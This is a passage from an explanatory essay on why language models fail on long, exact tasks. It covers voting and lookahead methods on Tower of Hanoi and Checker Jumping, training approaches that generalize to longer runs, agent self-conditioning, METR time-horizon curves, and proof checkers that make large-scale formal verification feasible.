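The cost rises steeply only when each call covers many moves. By this formula, ten moves per call cost only 9% more than one. The formula leaves out the expense of sending the prompt again with every call, so small groups of moves might even be cheaper in practice. But it also favours longer lists by assuming that only one wrong list competes with the right one and that a model is as accurate on the tenth move of a call as on the first.

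### Throwing away suspicious answers

MAKER discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and asks again. Examples printed by Meyerson and colleagues show why length is a warning sign. A clear answer can take 256 tokens, but one answer at step 539,011 ran to 2,048 tokens without finishing. The model had listed disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, so it found three legal moves where the strategy should leave exactly one. It then repeatedly rechecked the position, at one point raising the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think".

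Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. The researchers discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. This hardly changed the average error rate, because such long answers were rare, but it helped by removing errors that tended to recur at the same steps.

The format check rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught when the model had lost or duplicated a disk, as well as formatting errors. Another task would need its own version of this check, and some tasks may have no test this simple.

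### The million-step run

Before the full run, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of steps. The rates hardly changed with more disks, and small models without reasoning training did about as well as more advanced ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest commercial model for the full run. At its error rate, a 95% chance of success required $k=3$.

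The program sampled the first answer to each step at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. Most steps needed only the minimum of three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round. The final list of 1,048,575 moves contained no errors. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would have produced the same result.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 off a peg that the prompt listed from bottom to top as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Many answers treated 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these recorded the new position with disk 13 at the start of the list, and others with it at the end. MAKER counts the move and the position together, so the wrong votes split between two candidates, which must have helped the right one win.

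This step breaks the formula's assumption that every step has the same error rate. If that assumption held, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. There were many more such steps when long answers were allowed and formatting errors were repaired instead of rejected. A preliminary test had not revealed the problem, because no step went wrong twice in two runs over the same 10,000 steps. But a model with one error in 1,000 makes only about ten errors in such a run, so the test could easily have missed a handful of unusually hard steps among a million.

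*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect of correlated errors. If $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two of them, the share of right votes has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

When $\rho$ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as votes are added, and the majority becomes reliable. Otherwise it approaches $p(1-p)\rho$. When the same model votes repeatedly on each step, that limit is the variance in its accuracy between steps, which more votes can't reduce.

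Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between open models from different families that were voting to approve or reject. For voters who are right 80% of the time, it calculates that an unlimited number of votes would still leave an error rate between 4% and 18% at the correlations it typically found, compared with 20% for a single voter. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a quirk of one wording can't affect every vote.

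### What MAKER did not have to do

The Apple study tested whether a model could keep track of its place in a long procedure. In MAKER, the model doesn't have to. The prompt supplies the strategy, and the program supplies the position and the last move, counts the votes and determines when to go on to the next move. The run shows that no single move was too hard for a small model, even with 20 disks, but it is not evidence that the same model could work through eight disks by itself.

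Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution, not "insights" such as finding a strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes planning as the next step. A small experiment on multiplication did require the model to find the steps itself, though the tasks were much shorter. Calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into simpler ones, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers.

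The Tower of Hanoi is also already divided into moves. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that most real workflows are not, and that MAKER gets its reliability from repeated sampling without learning from experience. Both points are fair. The amount of sampling is less of a problem than they suggest, because the number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task, but someone still has to define the steps.

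Checking every step also cannot reveal that the plan is wrong. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for long computer simulations, which verifies each step before continuing. These checks caught many faults early but missed others, because the plan had left out a detail that a later step required or because two individually sound operations conflicted. Both of the failed runs the paper analyses involved a fault that had passed the check on its own step.

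### Steps that voting makes worse

Voting favors the answer the model gives most often. If the model is right 60% of the time on some step and its wrong answers all agree, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a right decision to 77%, and requiring a lead of ten raises it to 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same leads lower the chance to 23% and 2%.

Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé found many such steps in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, published in March 2026, they put the strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and compared three ways of working through it:

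- **Single response:** the model writes every move and every position in one answer.
- **Restart:** the model does as many moves as it chooses, and a new call continues from the position it has reached.
- **One step per call:** each call gets the current position and returns one move and the next position, as in MAKER but without the vote.

Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all as reasoning models, on both Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi. One step per call generally worked best. Restarting also keeps the context short, so the gain from using one step per call seems to come from isolating the steps as well as from reducing the text. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better with restarts on larger puzzles. They think this is because the model can restart at an easy position and continue through a hard one.

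Asking the model for one step per call has a weakness called the "no-recovery bottleneck". In each call, the model treats the position it is given as correct. If an earlier call has dropped a checker from the board, later calls have no history that would reveal the mistake. Voting could remove o4-mini's rare, scattered errors in the Tower of Hanoi, but not its errors on the few Checker Jumping steps that it usually got wrong.

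These hard steps differed between models. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker to a row where o4-mini left one out. Pushkin and Abbé therefore suggest combining models, though they did not test this.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Their remedy, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), spends more effort on steps where the model disagrees with itself:

1. Ask for the next move several times, usually as many times as there are checkers of each colour. If every answer agrees, accept it.
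2. If not, ask the model to write the next eight moves from the current position, and separately from the position one move earlier.
3. Discard any list from the earlier position that does not match the move already made. Count what each remaining list gives for the current step as a vote.
4. Repeat until one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier helps because a model may handle a difficult step better when it has worked its own way there. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's hardest step was step 63. It got that step right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

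The table gives the share of Checker Jumping puzzles solved. Voting here means MAKER's rule with a lead of three, but without discarding suspicious answers.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With LEAD |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
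| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

LEAD made a large difference wherever voting had failed. With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers of each colour but few or none with 13, 15 or 17. This pattern fits a weakness at particular positions that occur only on some board sizes. A limit on the length of a run could not produce it.

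Pushkin and Abbé tested LEAD with parts of the method removed. With 13 checkers, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without the look-ahead. It fell to zero when LEAD used only lists that began at the current position, which suggests that the second starting point matters most.

All of these methods use many tokens. With 13 checkers, o4-mini took about 460,000 tokens per solution at one step per call, 1.5 million with voting, and 7 million with LEAD, or about 36,000 per move. GPT-5.2 needed 43.5 million tokens for a solution with 17 checkers.

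LEAD also relies on disagreement among answers to find the hard steps. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers and Qwen with 16, the first round of answers often agreed on a wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 answers for each step instead of 16 or 17. If a model is wrong 90% of the time, 17 answers will all be wrong in about one case in six, but 70 answers will all be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. If a model is always wrong on some step, the error would still go unnoticed. To save money, the researchers drew these answers from a fixed pool of 70 per step, so the repeated runs at those two sizes are not fully independent.

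A change of notation might make much of this unnecessary. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of one symbol, and a row of red checkers is written as the letter R repeated, whereas each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, but they don't test the idea.

### When software keeps the record

Another option is to let software update the board, which would probably remove most of the errors in Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé took 32 votes on each step and found that o4-mini did about as well when it had to choose a move and make it as when they gave it the move to make. Choosing the move was therefore not the main difficulty.

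In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong choices of move, so a program that keeps the record should help less. This fits the October 2025 experiment by Su and colleagues, in which models still failed, and often got stuck in loops, when a program tracked the disks for them.

Su and colleagues compared the models' moves with those of a perfect player and of one who picks legal moves at random. As they added disks, the models' choices became less like either player's. The researchers conclude that the models were following fixed habits, which happen to be right on small puzzles and wrong on large ones. This is plausible, but a model stuck in a loop repeats the same few moves from the same few positions, so the growing distance from random play may only reflect the looping.

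MAKER also prompts for one move at a time and succeeded with 20 disks, so asking for single moves cannot be what made these models fail. Su and colleagues left the model to search for a solution itself, whereas MAKER's prompt specifies exactly how to choose each move. They also showed their models the full history of the game, including every detour, and did not try voting. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time, but providing the strategy probably matters most, because a model that knows the rule and the last move should not go in circles.

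### Training models for longer runs

All these methods leave the model unchanged. Another approach is to train models on short runs in a way that carries over to longer ones.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues at Apple tried this with state space models in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025). A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size memory with every token, so the computation per token stays the same. But a fixed-size memory has a limited number of possible states, and the model's answer depends on the state it is in when it begins writing that answer. If a task has more possible answers than the memory has states, the model must get some of them wrong.

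Malach and colleagues prove that tools remove this limit. A model that can store and reread information outside its own memory any number of times can learn, from suitable training examples, any task that a computer can perform, at any length. In their experiments, the tool was a pointer that the model could move along the text to read one token at a time. Mamba, a state space model with 130 million parameters, learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

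The Tower of Hanoi was harder. The models learned from puzzles of up to eight disks, solved with the same alternating rule that MAKER used. After each move, they reread the previous position disk by disk and wrote out the new one. The best version of Mamba solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles. The other four kinds of model, two of them transformers, did not succeed on puzzles with more than eight disks.

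A 12-disk solution in this format takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token counted as failure. Solving half of these puzzles means making about one error in 540,000 tokens, or one in 5,700 moves. That error rate is several times lower than a single answer from gpt-4.1-mini achieves, although Mamba could do nothing else. But the figure comes from the best of ten Mamba training runs that differed only in their random starting point. All ten got at least 99.75% of tokens right with 12 disks. A solution at 99.75% accuracy would still contain nearly 1,000 errors, so small differences between training runs determined whether a model solved half the puzzles or none.

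Mannem and colleagues had much less success with small transformers in June 2026. After training on puzzles with up to seven disks, their best model, a version of Google's T5, solved only a one-disk puzzle out of the nine held out for testing, and none with eight to ten disks. One likely reason is the small training set, since there were only 42 puzzles with up to seven disks, including those held out. The models also had to predict each position from the current one and the goal, with no strategy and no record of the last move, which is the hardest way to choose a move. The same model scored 81% on Blocks World puzzles larger than any it had trained on, but those solutions average fewer than nine moves.

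A newer approach does without written steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, work with looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering. They trained the model so that its state after each pass gives the situation after one more move, so a longer problem takes more passes. They also rescaled the state after each pass to stop its size from drifting.

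The task was to follow five items as pairs of them swapped boxes. After training on at most 32 moves, a model with half a billion parameters located all five items after 512 moves in 95.5% of tests. When the same model was trained to write out each step, it was perfect at the lengths it had trained on but scored 0.8% at 512 moves, no better than guessing. Results varied between training runs, especially in larger models, some of which did not generalize to longer problems at all. Five items in five boxes have only 120 possible arrangements, compared with 59,049 for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The model also had to report only the final arrangement, whereas a Tower of Hanoi solver has to write down every move.

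Wang and colleagues mostly trained on examples in which the situation after every move was known. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final result, so a model has very little to learn from on long tasks. A model that makes one error in 145 moves would need about 1,200 attempts, on average, to produce one correct ten-disk solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a method that also rewards partial progress. In one of its experiments, about 95% of attempts were usable for training, compared with about 0.2% when only the final outcome counted.

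## Do failures on puzzles predict failures in real work?

The Apple tests combined four conditions. Each move depended on the result of earlier moves, one illegal move ended the attempt, the model got no warning when it made a mistake, and it could not run code. Some real jobs meet all four conditions, but most meet only one or two. A model's puzzle results should best predict its performance on jobs that meet most of these conditions.

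### Two jobs of 500 steps

Suppose a company asks a model to move its customer records to a new database in 500 steps. Each step changes tables that earlier steps produced, and many steps need a decision about untidy data, so a script can't do the whole job. Nobody checks the results until the new system goes live. At step 40 the model drops the time zone from every appointment. The later steps use the wrong times without producing an error message.

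Suppose a model makes 500 changes to a program, each building on the ones before. It runs tests after every change. If a test fails, the model undoes the change and tries again.

Say the model gets 1% of steps wrong in both jobs. The migration then contains five errors on average, and by the $p^n$ formula it has a 0.7% chance of containing none. For the programming job, let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate and $d$ the share of errors that the tests catch. The model keeps a change if it is right, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$, or if it is wrong and the tests miss it, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-d)$. The error rate among the changes it keeps is therefore

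$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon(1-d)}{1-\varepsilon d}.$$

| Errors the tests catch | Errors left, on average | Chance that none are left |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none (the migration) | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Tests that catch 90% of errors help about as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many. They also add little work, because the model has to repeat only about five changes. A perfect test at the end would be far less useful, because it would show that something was wrong but not where. A model that started again after each failure would need about 150 complete runs on average, or 76,000 steps.

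Tolerating errors has much the same effect as detecting them. If nine out of ten mistakes in the migration are harmless, the chance of a usable database rises from 0.7% to about 60%.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt at a change is as likely to succeed as the first. This assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the few Checker Jumping steps where o4-mini usually failed. On a step like that, the model might fail the tests repeatedly and never finish. This is still better than the migration, because someone can see that the run has stalled. Tests give less protection when the model has misread the request and also wrote the tests, since they will then contain the same misreading.

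### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Failed attempts also stay in the model's context, where they could cause self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. They went through failed runs that other researchers had already annotated and counted those where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes:

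| Test | What the agent does | Failures that resemble self-conditioning |
|:---|:---|---:|
| ALFWorld | household tasks in a simulated home | about 48% |
| WebShop | shopping on a simulated website | about 33% |
| GAIA | questions that require research and tools | about 20% |

One WebShop agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, the agent's notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had done there, and all its later notes left out the same information. This is much like a Tower of Hanoi solver losing track of the disks.

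Sinha and colleagues warn that whether a step was correct is a matter of judgement on tasks like these. In the running-total experiment, they could test whether one error caused another by planting errors and measuring what followed, but here they could only examine what had already happened. An agent that misunderstands a task will make the same mistake twice even if the first has no influence on the second. The percentages measure how often failing agents repeat themselves, and only some of that repetition may be self-conditioning.

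Remedies that work on puzzles carry over to real work less well than the failures do. Gemma3 12B kept a running total much more accurately when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the last few turns, which contained fewer of its own mistakes. This works because the model needs only the latest total from previous turns. By contrast, an agent looking for a mug would search the same cupboards again if it could no longer see where it had already looked.

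### How success falls as tasks get longer

The best-known measurements of agents on longer work come from METR, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, called the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster.

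Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that these lengths doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the agents could do nearly all the tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

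METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

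The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

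The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents' success falls in the way the $p^n$ formula predicts, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing in each minute explained METR's results well. If $h$ is the 50% length, an agent's success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

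An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant, as before. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. Newer agents can do longer tasks, but $k$, and so the shape of the curve, has hardly changed over the years. For people, $k$ was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% length as an agent would do better on very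 long tasks and worse on very short ones.

This doesn't show that an agent gets more reliable partway through a job. The curves compare success on tasks of different lengths and don't show where each run first went wrong, as the Apple study did. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, that would fall to 12% on four-hour tasks, but it falls only to 36%, because the agent still completes most of the tasks on which its half-life is eight hours.

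METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a mixture of this sort. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's success therefore depends heavily on the particular task as well as on its length.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the length by ten. If difficulty rises this unevenly, an AI's failure rate per minute of human time can't be constant.

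### What a 50% length implies about 99%

An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed 99 times out of 100. METR does not publish the task length at which agents succeed that often. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% length gives only an estimate, which depends heavily on the choice of curve.

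GPT-5 is a convenient example because its 80% length is also known. It was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. I calculated the values in the table starting from the 50% length of 2 hours 17 minutes. For the last row, I used METR's type of curve, drawn through both published lengths.

| Curve | 80% length | 99% length |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
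| Weibull with $k = 0.6$ | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
| METR's type of curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |

Assuming a constant failure rate overestimates the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, as expected from Ord's correction. For 99% success, the estimated lengths range from seconds to minutes. The disagreement is even wider in Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% length one-twentieth of that given by METR's type of curve. METR's type fits slightly better overall, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain".

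The 99% lengths may also be too short. METR (2026) explains in a March note that failures on the easiest tasks strongly affect its curve and tend to make it too shallow. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% length by up to 35% and raise the 80% length by up to 100%. A steeper curve would raise the 99% length as well. But on every curve in the table, the 99% length is at most about 1/69 of the 50% length.

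There is more direct evidence that models are less dependable on short tasks than their best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

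Part of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not give an error rate for easy questions in general. They are also weak evidence about puzzles written in text, because 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception. But they show that a model can fail at a task it is plainly able to do, even when the task has only one step.

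### Where the comparison with puzzles breaks down

Puzzles and agent tasks differ most at lengths where models are still reliable. In the ten-disk experiments by Raju and Netrapalli, the fitted success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 98% at 63 moves and 50% at 130. On the type of curve METR fits to agent tasks, the length at which GPT-5 succeeds 98% of the time is less than a hundredth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The moves in a puzzle are all alike, so a model that can make 130 of them will rarely fail at 30. Agent tasks vary, and even a short one may require something the model can't do. Someone who judged agents by the Tower of Hanoi would therefore overestimate their reliability on short tasks.

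Success at long exact execution can also overstate how well a model does other work. GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers from a dictionary with 80% success. That would take a person about three hours at five seconds per number, but on METR's tasks, GPT-5 achieved 80% success only on tasks that take people up to 25 minutes. Software tasks can require several new ideas, whereas the addition task repeats the same simple step.

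Sinha and colleagues consider doing well on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. It may not even be necessary, since an agent with tools can leave a long sum to a program. They also point out that a real job may have several correct plans, so an agent that departs from the expected one may not have made a mistake.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear goals, need no background knowledge of a company or its code, and are scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is a long chain of exact steps, so puzzle results could not have predicted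 these failures.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measurements with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because the projections are extrapolated from other benchmark scores and the companies' staff give models different work from METR's. But a gap that large suggests that tidy tasks don't measure most of the difficulty of real research.

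### Long exact work with a checker

Some real work is as long and strict as any puzzle, and models now succeed at it because a program checks every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, and it used to take experts years. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

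*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million lines per library. Without a checker, even one wrong line in a million would have spoiled about three-quarters of proofs that long. With a checker, this case is the same as the programming job with $d$ equal to 1 for errors in the proof itself.

A checker such as Lean does not keep track of the work or choose which theorem to prove next, though. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, SiliconANGLE reports. In several early attempts that failed, according to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform that kept a shared graph of the theorem statements, which the agents used to choose their next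 task. MAKER solved the same problem in the Tower of Hanoi by having a program store the positions of the disks.

Passing a checker also doesn't show that the agents proved the right thing. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of Runtime Verification, a software verification company, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a piece of Anthropic's software into Lean and found real bugs, leading to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this a good way to find bugs but point out that a proof covers only the model of the software and the specification that someone wrote for it. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. A checker could confirm that a database migration never loses a customer record and still accept the missing time zones if nobody had specified that appointment times must stay the same.
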